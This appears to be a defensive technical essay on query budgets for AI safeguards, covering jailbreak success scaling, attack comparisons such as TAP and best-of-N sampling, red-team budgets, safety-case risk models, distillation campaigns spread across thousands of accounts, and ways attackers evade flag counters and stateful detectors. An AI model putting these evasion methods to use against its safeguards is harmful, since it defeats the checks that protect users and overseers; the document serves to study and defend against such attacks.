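Because an outside attacker needs only one input that gets past a deployed safeguard, anyone who sets a query limit for outsiders has to estimate how many tries that takes. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an input succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000 on each try. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent, so the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker needs 693 tries for an even chance and 2,995 for a 95 per cent chance. These numbers are roughly proportional to 1/p, so a safeguard that makes success ten times rarer forces the attacker to send about ten times as many queries.

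### Why the curve flattens

Researchers usually test an attack on a list of target behaviours, such as 200 harmful requests, and report the *attack success rate*, the share of targets the attack achieves within a stated number of queries. The formula above holds for each target but not for the average over targets that differ in difficulty.

Suppose an attack works once in 10 tries on half the targets and once in 10,000 tries on the other half. A single try succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average. After 100 tries, the attack has broken nearly all the easy targets and almost none of the hard ones, or about 50 per cent of the total. It would have broken 99 per cent if every target had a 5 per cent chance of breaking on each try. The share broken rises to only 55 per cent after 1,000 tries, but reaches 82 per cent after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 might wrongly conclude that more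 tries would break few additional targets.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and other models, using 159 harmful requests. On each request, the chance that every try had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over requests improved much more slowly and followed a power law,

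−ln(attack success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b).

Once the attack has succeeded on most targets, the left-hand side is close to the share of targets that remain unbroken. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries halves that share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a curve arises only when enough targets have success chances close to zero, and that the number of these hard targets determines b. Llama 3 8B did not fit the power law. The attack broke it on every request within the budget, so no group of very hard targets slowed the rise in the average success rate.

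### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Testing every target 1,000 times is expensive, so a tester may want to predict the result from fewer tries. Putting each target's observed success rate into the formula underestimates the risk, because it treats a target that survived 100 tries as unbreakable when the true chance of success on each try might be 1 in 500.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this with a method called SABER. They assume that the targets' success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many targets have chances close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of targets that survive N tries, and for large N,

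attack success rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The tester makes n tries at each target, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best then starts from the success rate measured at n tries and uses only α to extend it:

predicted rate at N tries = 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n/N)^α.

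If 100 tries break 60 per cent of the targets and α is 0.3, the 40 per cent still standing shrinks to 20 per cent at 1,000 tries and 10 per cent at 10,000. Reaching a success rate of 95 per cent would take about 102,000 tries. A larger α makes the risk grow faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6 per cent, while SABER predicted 89.4 and the obvious method 77.2. SABER's largest error across the twelve combinations was an underestimate of about 6 points. With only 40 of the requests, its mean error rose to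 2.9 points, so a small team could use it too.

SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. In three cases, it predicted from 200 tries that the attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 tries per target to reach a 95 per cent success rate. They actually needed 484, 320 and 223.

These results support extrapolating about tenfold, to 1,000 tries. Beyond that, the prediction depends on the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, where the tester has the least data. The method also assumes that an attacker's chance on a given target stays the same from one try to the next, so someone who learns from each refusal may do better than predicted. The parameters apply only to the attack, model, judge and list of requests that produced them. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 tries was 97.6 per cent with one judge and 88.0 per cent with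 the other. A judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated tries, which may account for part of the rise in the success rate.

### The record from image classifiers

Researchers were counting attackers' queries years before chatbots were common. In the usual experiment, the attacker makes small changes to a photograph until a classifier mislabels it. This is a *black-box attack*, which uses only the system's outputs. *Blacklight* (2020) separates *score-based* attacks, which use the classifier's confidence in each label, from *decision-based* attacks, which use only the label it assigns.

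The table gives results on ImageNet photographs from *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), *Square Attack* (2019), *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) and a survey, *Back in Black* (2021).

| What the classifier returned | Attacker's goal | Average queries | Success rate | Source |
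|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Any wrong label | 1,660 | 80.3% | *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* |
| Scores | Any wrong label | 957 | 96.6% | *Square Attack*, for an earlier method |
| Scores | Any wrong label | 197 | 99.7% | *Square Attack*, for its own method |
| Decision only | Any wrong label | 11,742 | 100% | *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* |
| Decision only | One chosen label | 1.52 million | 94% | *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* |
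| Decision only | Any wrong label | 748 | 98.9% | *Back in Black* |

The experiments differed in how much they allowed the image to change, so only large differences in query counts are meaningful. Hiding the scores increased the number of queries attacks needed, but by 2021 an attack that saw only decisions needed fewer than some score-based attacks had needed two years earlier. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compared 29 query-based attacks, found that decision-based attacks improved in both success and efficiency from 2017 to 2022. Estimates of how many queries an attacker needs can therefore go out of date quickly. They can also be wrong when published, as when *Blacklight* estimated that even the most efficient attacks needed thousands of queries, although *Square Attack* had already reported averages below 200.

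Averages also overstate how many queries the easy targets need. The attack that averaged 197 queries had a median of 24, because a few difficult images used most of the queries. A limit of 24 queries per image would still have allowed about half of its successes.

### Language models at equal query budgets

For a long time, studies of language models compared attacks that used very different numbers of queries. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticised this practice in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, along with the related habit of comparing success on a single try with success over many tries. They also showed that the same attack on the same model succeeded on between 71 and 85 per cent of targets, depending on other reasonable choices about how to set up the test.

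*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on five models using 200 harmful requests, and gave each attack the same budget of up to 100 queries per target. Every response the model generated counted as a query, including refusals, blocked responses and any the attack used to warm up, so an attack that requested ten responses at once used ten queries.

On Llama 3.1 8B, which of two attacks looked stronger depended on the number of queries allowed. With 5 queries, an attack called TAP succeeded on 60.5 per cent of targets and best-of-N sampling, which tries many random variants, on 43.5 per cent. With 100 queries, TAP succeeded on 91.5 per cent and best-of-N sampling on 96.0 per cent. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the gap is more than three standard errors at 5 queries and slightly less than two at 100, so the result at 100 queries is less certain. Feng, Liu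 and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where best-of-N sampling was weaker than another attack on the first try but overtook it at 15 tries.

The ranking also depended on the model. With 100 queries on GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0 per cent of targets and best-of-N sampling on 54.5 per cent. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, best-of-N sampling did better, succeeding on 71.0 per cent of targets compared with 22.5 per cent for TAP.

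The number of queries varied even more than the success rates. Averaged over the five models, the most efficient attack used 3.9 queries per target and succeeded on 98.7 per cent of targets. Best-of-N sampling used 42.5 queries and succeeded on 81.3 per cent. The attack with the highest average used 80.4 queries and succeeded on only 27.7 per cent. These averages count each failure as the full 100 queries, which is fairer than averaging over successes alone, as *Square Attack* did in its main comparison. An attack that breaks half its targets in 10 queries each and fails on the rest would average 10 queries over successes alone, but 55 with failures included.

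A query limit has little effect on some attacks. One set of eight ready-made prompts succeeded on 90.7 per cent of targets on average, and one of those prompts alone succeeded on 62 per cent of targets on Llama 3.1 8B. A limit of ten queries per day would not have slowed this attack.

Newer models resisted the simple attacks better. In a separate test with 100 requests and a limit of 20 queries, best-of-N sampling succeeded on 7 per cent of requests to GPT-5, 2 per cent to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 per cent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack that He and colleagues developed succeeded on 85, 80 and 46 per cent respectively. A tester who had tried only best-of-N sampling would have thought GPT-5 quite secure, even though the other attack could break it in about seven queries on average. Any estimate of the queries needed is therefore an upper estimate, which a new attack may lower.

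### Equal compute instead of equal queries

An attacker also needs computation for the work done between queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the total computation each attack used, including the target model's responses and the judge's verdicts. It plotted success against computation and recorded how much computation an attack needed to break half the targets.

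The table compares two attacks that an outsider could carry out. PAIR uses a second AI model, while the other uses ready-made templates. The units are trillions of arithmetic operations per target.

| Target model | PAIR: success in 10 queries | Templates: success in 10 queries | PAIR: computation for 50% success | Templates: computation for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version) | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
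| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with added safety training | 75% | 83% | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On the first three models, PAIR does better than the templates with 10 queries, but the templates reach 50 per cent success with about half to two-thirds of the computation PAIR needs. An attacker with few queries would choose PAIR, and one with little computing power would choose the templates. The amount of computation can also change which model looks safer. Against PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3 4B resisted better at low levels, and the version with added safety training resisted better at higher ones.

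The average over all requests can hide the kinds of harm for which the model is easiest to attack. In the safety-trained model, the computation needed for 50 per cent success with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. A query limit based on the average would be too high for cybercrime.

He et al. object that outsiders cannot know how much computation a closed model uses, and that two attacks using equal computation may send very different numbers of queries. Ehghaghi et al. reply in effect that counting queries treats all steps as equal, however much computation each takes. The number of queries is more useful for setting a query budget, because the company can see and limit queries. Measuring computation helps to judge whether an attacker has enough computing power to switch to a method that needs fewer queries.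 The evidence on computation is also narrower, since the experiments stopped at 10 queries and used only open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Attackers can do some of their work without querying the model they are attacking, and a query budget cannot limit that work. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one small open model and sent them to a larger one, the attacks succeeded on 15 per cent of targets within 10 queries. The success rate soon levelled off, so extra preparation of this kind would not have helped much.

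### What a red team's budget supports

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. If it fails within 100 queries, that is evidence about attackers who use similar methods and send at most 100 queries, but little evidence about attackers who can send more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated 12 published defences. The attacks were adapted to each defence and had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

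The red team therefore needs at least as many queries as the attacker, and even that many can show little about the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the red team makes 1,000 independent tries at one target and all fail. This would happen 5 per cent of the time even if each try had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, and an equally skilled attacker with 1,000 tries would then have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance, the red team would need about 58,000 tries without a success.

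A tester can reduce this cost by using many targets and fitting a curve, as SABER does, as long as some of the tries succeed. But the curve applies only to the attack used to produce it, so the tester may learn more by spending money on a wider range of attacks than on further tries with one of them.

The attacker's budget should include the queries of everyone who shares results. If 200 people each send 50 queries and publish whatever works, the red team has to match 10,000 queries. The number of targets, like the size of a holdout, affects how precisely the red team can measure an attack's success rate. For an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues put the margin of error at about 8 percentage points.

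A useful statement of robustness specifies the attacks, the number of queries per target, the number of targets and the judge. Another team can check a claim such as "Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 7 per cent of 100 requests within 20 queries", but "The model resists jailbreaks" omits the conditions that determine whether it is true.

### From attacker effort to risk

The harm a deployed system is likely to cause depends on how many people try to misuse it and how soon they give up, as well as on their success rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these factors. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns novices who act alone, have less than $30,000 and need help from an AI assistant over several weeks.

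Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need. Red team members then try to get the model to answer them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Members can submit answers for grading without penalty, but only once every five minutes, so that they cannot rely on guessing.

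Banning red team accounts would waste the team's time, so the developer instead tells members when they would have been banned and adds a delay to their recorded time. The developer sets this delay based on a separate team's measurements of how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

The developer then calculates how the safeguards slow an attacker down. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day when the assistant has no safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. A novice who would have made r requests in r/Q days now needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress. In symbols,

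p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q),

where p(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days of work. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Subtracting the expected harm without any AI assistant gives the amount the assistant adds.

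Suppose a project needs answers to 60 requests and a novice makes two a day, so it takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days and three bans delay the novice by 5 days each, the project takes 75 days. Of 40 people who try each year, half would continue for 30 days but only a tenth for 75. If one in ten of those who get all 60 answers causes the harm, the expected number of successes falls from 2 a year to 0.4. If 0.1 a year would have happened without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.3 a year with the safeguards instead of 1.9. The safeguards can therefore reduce the risk even though each of them can be broken.

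Clymer and colleagues also model what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works for nearly any harmful request. In their simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time. The simulation uses example values. The argument also fails for harms that need only a few days or a few requests.

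The estimate depends on the red team as much as on the formula. The team's members should be more capable than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources and earn more when they succeed. They should not own shares in the developer, which would give them a reason to let the system pass. In the example, the developer does not train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, apart from routine repairs, because the safeguards could then overfit to this team's methods and look stronger than they are.

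The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that attempts are independent, that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that time is the only thing the assistant changes. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and suggest choosing cautious values. The number of attempts and attackers' patience are probably the weakest inputs, because they come from expert judgement and no red team can measure them. The model is still useful for finding which of these guesses the conclusion depends on.

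### A daily limit in days of delay

A rate limit lets us convert the number of queries into time, which this model uses. Suppose a company allows each account 50 queries a day, and the novice above has one account and needs answers to the same 60 requests. The averages that He et al. measured across five models provide a rough guide.

With best-of-N sampling, 60 requests at 42.5 queries each take 2,550 queries, or 51 days at 50 queries a day. About 11 of the requests would still have no answer, because the attack does not succeed within 100 queries on 18.7 per cent of targets. The most efficient attack takes 234 queries for the same 60 requests, so the novice finishes on the fifth day, with about one request unanswered.

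The limit therefore gives the company weeks to notice the first attack and only days to notice the second. Reducing it to 10 queries a day would extend these times to 255 and 24 days, but would obstruct many ordinary users unless the limit counted only suspicious queries. The delay is shorter if the attacker has several accounts or once someone finds a universal jailbreak. If every request then needs one query, 60 requests take two days at 50 queries a day and six days at 10.

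## Enforce the budget and retire the test

An attacker who splits queries across ten accounts can send 51 days' worth in just over five days. Account splitting, or spreading queries over several identities, also weakens a budget on a holdout. Whoever enforces a budget must first decide whose queries to count together.

### One budget for the whole test

The Ladder, which changes a displayed best score only after a clear improvement, limits what one account can learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* extends its guarantee to a developer with several accounts. For M accounts, k queries in total, n prompts and a display step of η, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* proves that

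P(error > η) ≤ exp(−η²n/2 + (M/η + 1) ln(2k) + 1).

Each account's displayed figure can change at most 1/η times, so M accounts allow up to M/η changes, and the developer learns something from every change. For a given margin, the number of prompts the guarantee requires therefore grows almost in proportion to M. With 100 queries in total, a step of 10 points and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 12,500 prompts for one account and 108,000 for ten. By the transcript count, 100 ordinary scores rounded to the nearest 10 points require about 48,000. With five or more accounts, the Ladder's guarantee therefore requires more prompts than the guarantee for the plain scoring it was meant to replace.

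This is an upper bound, and no known attack reaches it. But in the extreme case, a developer who opens a new account for every submission is certain to see every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. With every score visible, the boosting attack raised the score from 50 to about 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions in a simulation with 1,000 test items.

A developer with two accounts can defeat a leaderboard that shows only ranks, provided it never reports a tie. One account submits random yes-or-no labels, and the other submits the same list with one label reversed. Whichever account is behind then submits the leader's list with one more label reversed. If it overtakes the leader, the new label is correct, and if the ranks stay the same, the old label was correct. Repeating this for each label gives the developer a perfect score after about as many submissions as there are items. Rounding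 the scores before ranking them hides such small differences.

An evaluator can't always tell separate developers from a single developer with many accounts. If ten developers each receive 20 pass-or-fail answers on 1,000 prompts and never share them, a margin of 10 points covers all ten final models. If they pool the answers, the margin has to be 27 points.

The safest approach is therefore to set one budget for the whole test and count every answer against it, whoever receives it. For a margin of 10 points, 1,000 prompts can support 23 pass-or-fail answers in total, or two for each of the ten developers. If the evaluator could be sure that the developers were separate, it could allow each of them 20. Reliable identity checks can therefore allow as many extra answers as a much larger holdout would.

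The same applies to a gate that closes at the first pass. If five accounts each have their own gate and 20 tries, there are about 4.1 million possible sequences of answers, and the margin on 1,000 prompts is 9.7 points. A single gate shared by all five accounts allows only 101 sequences over the same 100 tries, and the margin falls to 6.4 points. However, once one developer passes, the next needs a new test.

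A shared budget also lets one developer use up everyone's queries. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning each organisation a share before testing begins, and by keeping some answers in reserve for appeals.

### How many accounts a determined querier can get

A company that sells access to a model cannot close the service after 23 answers, so it usually limits each account's queries. Campaigns to copy models show that these limits can achieve little on their own. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the responses of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but some also collect a competitor's responses without permission.

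Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network, a service that resells access, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies. It gives enough detail on four of the companies to estimate how heavily they used each account.

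| Company named by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 50 exchanges a day would have slowed the first two campaigns but would hardly have affected the average account in the other two. Many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day, so no practical limit per account would have stopped Moonshot. Bans had a similar weakness, because after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

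Most of these queriers wanted large numbers of useful responses, whereas someone attacking a safeguard may need only one. But one company did search for ways past a safeguard, sending more than 12,000 requests that each used a different technique to try to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. At 50 queries a day, one account would have needed more than 240 days for that search. A pool of 5,000 accounts could finish it with two or three queries each.

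Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. Its evidence includes shared payment methods, matching IP addresses and similar requests sent at coordinated times. It can also require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and its estimate would omit any campaign it failed to detect. The reduction came from several defences at once, including measures that make the hidden reasoning harder to extract, so it does not show how much the account checks contributed.

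### Which queries should cost more

Counting every query equally treats a customer's holiday photograph like an attacker's tenth attempt to upload a forbidden one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that an attacker's costs are unequal too. A *flagged* query is one that the filter classifies as bad, and it can lead to throttling or a ban. They measure the cost of an attack as

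cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one.

In the paper's tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 per cent of the queries were of the flagged kind. Most of these attacks search for the boundary between blocked and accepted images by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. With 10,000 possible positions, this takes about 14 queries, roughly half of them flagged. The paper's alternative starts on the accepted side and moves towards the boundary in small steps. It may need thousands of queries, but only the last one is flagged. Searching first in 100 large steps and then in 100 small ones takes at most 200 queries, two of them flagged.

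Debenedetti and colleagues tried this approach on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a given level of distortion, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The quieter version needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. Meta's published policy restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under such a rule, the original attack would take 25 accounts and the quieter one 12.

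For this attack, the change is worthwhile once a flag is about as bad for the attacker as one ordinary query. Other attacks benefit less. Some of the stealthier versions in the paper needed 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless queries, which is worthwhile only if a flag is about 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary query.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the earlier work paid too little attention to harmless queries, since a quiet attack may need millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. This is a reason to limit both. At the 2,400 posts a day that Twitter allowed, a million harmless queries would take one account more than a year. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That is true only if someone counts them across accounts, because 12 accounts with seven violations each look much less suspicious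 than one account with 79.

A strict limit on flagged queries can hinder attackers more than a daily limit on all queries. A novice who seeks answers to 60 harmful requests needs 2,550 queries with best-of-N sampling. If the filter flags every failed try and the company closes an account after seven flags, the novice needs about 357 accounts. The most efficient attack takes 234 queries and would need about 25 accounts. A daily limit of 50 queries would delay the same attack by only a few days.

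The count should cover only a recent period, because even a good filter's mistakes add up over time. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless query in 1,000, a customer who sends 20 a day collects seven false flags in about a year. Over 30 days, the same customer's chance of seven or more is about three in a million if the mistakes are independent. Often they are not, because some customers' work triggers the filter repeatedly. A toxicologist who also sends 20 queries a day, and whose questions trigger the filter 5 per cent of the time, would reach seven flags in about a week.

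Counting flags also misses the most important query, the one that succeeds, because the filter does not flag it. An attacker who develops the attack on another model may send no flagged queries. Such transferred attacks fail more often, but a ban rule does not stop the ones that work.

### Detecting related queries

An attacker's harmless queries can still reveal the attack if they resemble one another. A *stateful* detector stores a record of earlier queries, compares each new one with them and raises an alarm when the similarity suggests a search for a successful attack. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three recent detectors for image classifiers. The detectors' developers had all reported complete success against an earlier attack designed to evade detection.

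The GWAD detector examines the pattern of changes from one query to the next, QPA builds networks of related queries, and AdvQDet compares images by their content. Ali and colleagues tested them with a standard attack and a new one whose queries look less alike. They also let the attacker start again after the detector's memory had been cleared.

| Detector | Attack | Restarts | Success rate | Share of queries detected |
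|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Standard | 0 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | New | 14 | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Standard | 21 | 49.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | New | 21 | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | New | 21 | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The third row shows that a detector can recognise nearly every query in an attack and still fail to stop it. Each restart gives the attacker a few more queries before the first alarm, and some images need only one or two. Ali and colleagues also allowed larger changes to the images in later restarts, so the success rates after many restarts partly reflect those larger changes. With the smallest changes and no restarts, the new attack succeeded against AdvQDet on only 21 per cent of images.

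The last two rows show the effect of *input randomisation*. Before comparing and classifying an image, the system crops it at random and resizes it, which makes the attacker's disguise less effective. This lowered the attack's success rate from 75.5 to 49.0 per cent, a far larger difference than chance would explain with 200 images. An attacker can respond by sending more queries, but in a single run, increasing the budget from 700 to 5,000 queries, along with other adjustments, raised the success rate only from 11 to 17 per cent.

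Alarms are more useful if they count towards a ban. In one run of 700 queries against AdvQDet, the new attack set off up to 284 alarms, enough to close 40 accounts if each is banned after seven alarms. QPA set off about 18, which would close only two. Success rates alone therefore understate how much AdvQDet could help enforce bans.

False alarms would also close accounts. On photographs of traffic signs, which look much alike, AdvQDet mistook all 60 images of a 20 km/h sign for part of an attack on a different sign. A stricter similarity threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 33 per cent for that sign, but it was still 73 per cent for the 80 km/h sign. An honest user who works with many similar inputs would be wrongly flagged in the same way.

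Memory is also a constraint. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users, and QPA clears its records every 24 hours. An attacker can wait for the reset or continue from another account, so the records must cover all accounts and be kept longer than an attacker is likely to wait.

These results come from image classifiers that returned confidence scores, so the rates may not apply to language models, but the need to look across accounts still does. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless on its own but was recognisable as part of a distillation campaign when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations.

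### Write the access rules before the first query

An evaluator can control access to a holdout much more closely than a company can control access to an open service. Regulators already treat reuse as part of testing. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, includes a section called "Test Data Reuse" in its guidance on software that helps detect abnormalities in medical images. The companion guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makes nonbinding recommendations. An evaluator who wants enforceable rules should put them in an agreement with the developer before the first query.

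The agreement should state who may see the test items, and it should exclude developers. This is hard to ensure when the developer hosts the model, because every prompt arrives on the developer's servers. ARC Prize addresses this by having companies agree not to retain its tasks. Running the model on the evaluator's hardware gives stronger protection, if the developer is willing to hand over the model.

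Intermediaries can also expose hidden prompts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the responses as those of its own model, Kimi. An evaluator whose prompts were forwarded this way would have scored the wrong model and revealed the prompts to a second company. Anthropic also found that some resellers record exchanges and sell them for training. Evaluators should therefore never send hidden prompts through a reseller or routing service.

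A log should record every submission, the organisation behind it, a fingerprint of the exact model, the answer returned and everyone who opened the test items. The evaluator can then correct the query count later. If two developers who each received 20 pass-or-fail answers on 1,000 prompts turn out to be the same organisation, the margin on their final model rises from 9.4 to 12.5 percentage points. The evaluator can retest that model on new prompts instead of discarding every result.

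Developers who fail the test need some guidance. The evaluator can give them a practice set, separate from the holdout, with full responses and explanations, as long as results on it never count towards approval. On the holdout, developers should learn only "fail", or whatever answer the budget allows.

An evaluator that adds noise should store each answer and return the same one if the developer resubmits an identical model. Otherwise, the developer could resubmit the model many times and average out the noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured a similar effect when firms disguise confidential prices before sending them to a cloud language model. When one of the disguises used new random values for each query, an attacker's success in estimating profit margins rose from 25.0 per cent after one query to 59.4 per cent after sixteen. Reusing the same random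 values largely prevented the increase. The evaluator must apply stored answers across all accounts, and a slightly altered model still counts as a new query.

### When and how to replace items

A test should be retired when its budget runs out, when its items leak or on a date fixed in advance, whichever comes first. A budget of 23 answers can run out within a week. The date matters because prompts that represented users' requests two years ago may no longer do so.

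Replacing only the items a model failed makes the next test too easy for that model to pass. Suppose a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts. The evaluator shows the developer those 20, replaces them with new ones and tests the same model again. If it responds as before, it passes all 980 old prompts and fails, on average, 0.4 of the 20 new ones. It would almost certainly meet a limit of 6 failures, although the model has not changed.

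Replacing items at random avoids this problem but restores the test only gradually. If an evaluator replaces a random tenth of the holdout every three months, about 48 per cent of the original items remain after seven rounds. An overstatement of 8 points on the original items would still add nearly 4 points to the overall score. A final approval therefore needs an entirely new set, or at least a score based only on items that no earlier answer depended on.

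New items may also be harder or easier than the old ones. In the ImageNet replication, a detail of the selection process could change average accuracy by 14 points. Before switching, the evaluator can run several reference models on both sets and compare the results, without returning the scores to any developer seeking approval.

### What a report should disclose

A reader cannot judge a score without knowing how many times the holdout had already been queried. Six facts cover most of what the reader needs to know.

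| Fact | What to include |
|---|---|
| Number of items, n | Independent items, with paraphrases of one request counted together |
| Number of queries, k | Every submission that received an answer, including failures and abandoned models |
| Answer format | Exact score, rounded score or pass and fail; any noise; results by category |
| Rounds | How many batches the developer submitted, and which came after earlier results |
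| Accounts | The organisations that saw answers, and all the accounts they used |
| Retirement date | When the evaluator stopped using the items, or when it will |

Suppose a report states that a developer passed a gate with 1,000 prompts, a limit of 6 failures and at most 20 tries. A reader can work out that a series of models, each with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, had at most a 0.46 per cent chance of producing that pass. If the developer had also made 80 failed tries through other accounts, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, but the reported score would be the same.

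Li and colleagues usefully disclose that they evaluated their main attackers on the test data several times during development, including after they changed how the data were generated. They then froze the attacker and tested it on newly generated firms. On the original test data, using new random values instead of reusing the old ones increased the attacker's gain by 29.4 percentage points. On the new data, the increase was 25.6 points. The 95 per cent intervals (18.3 to 40.6 and 12.8 to 38.3) overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance, and the effect remains clear on the new data.

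The disclosure could go further. Readers cannot calculate a margin from "several times", and the paper does not list what changed after each evaluation. The new firms also came from the same program as the old ones, so they could reveal overfitting to particular firms but not a mistake in how the program imitates real businesses. For a different group of attackers, which used language models, Li and colleagues fixed the measures and the success criterion beforehand and ran the test once. They also mention a planned measure that they did not run. Such details take only a few lines and make selective reporting easier to notice.

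### What enforcement costs honest users

Strict enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers in Anthropic's new defences wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. On a service with a million legitimate requests an hour, that could still mean hundreds of mistakes an hour, and Anthropic may charge for the legitimate requests it blocks.

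Bans make errors in enforcement more serious. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for violations of all kinds, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If one in 1,000 of those bans was a mistake, 1,450 legitimate accounts lost access.

Researchers are more likely than most customers to be flagged, because their work resembles an attack. A red team may need about 58,000 failed attempts to show that a safeguard is strong. If the filter flagged all of them and seven flags closed an account, the team would need more than 8,000 accounts. It would also send many variations of the same prompts, which a detector of related queries is designed to catch.

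Companies can give such teams registered accounts with higher limits, but attackers want those accounts too. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent accounts most often exploited these routes. A university laboratory can probably pass such checks more easily than an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them.

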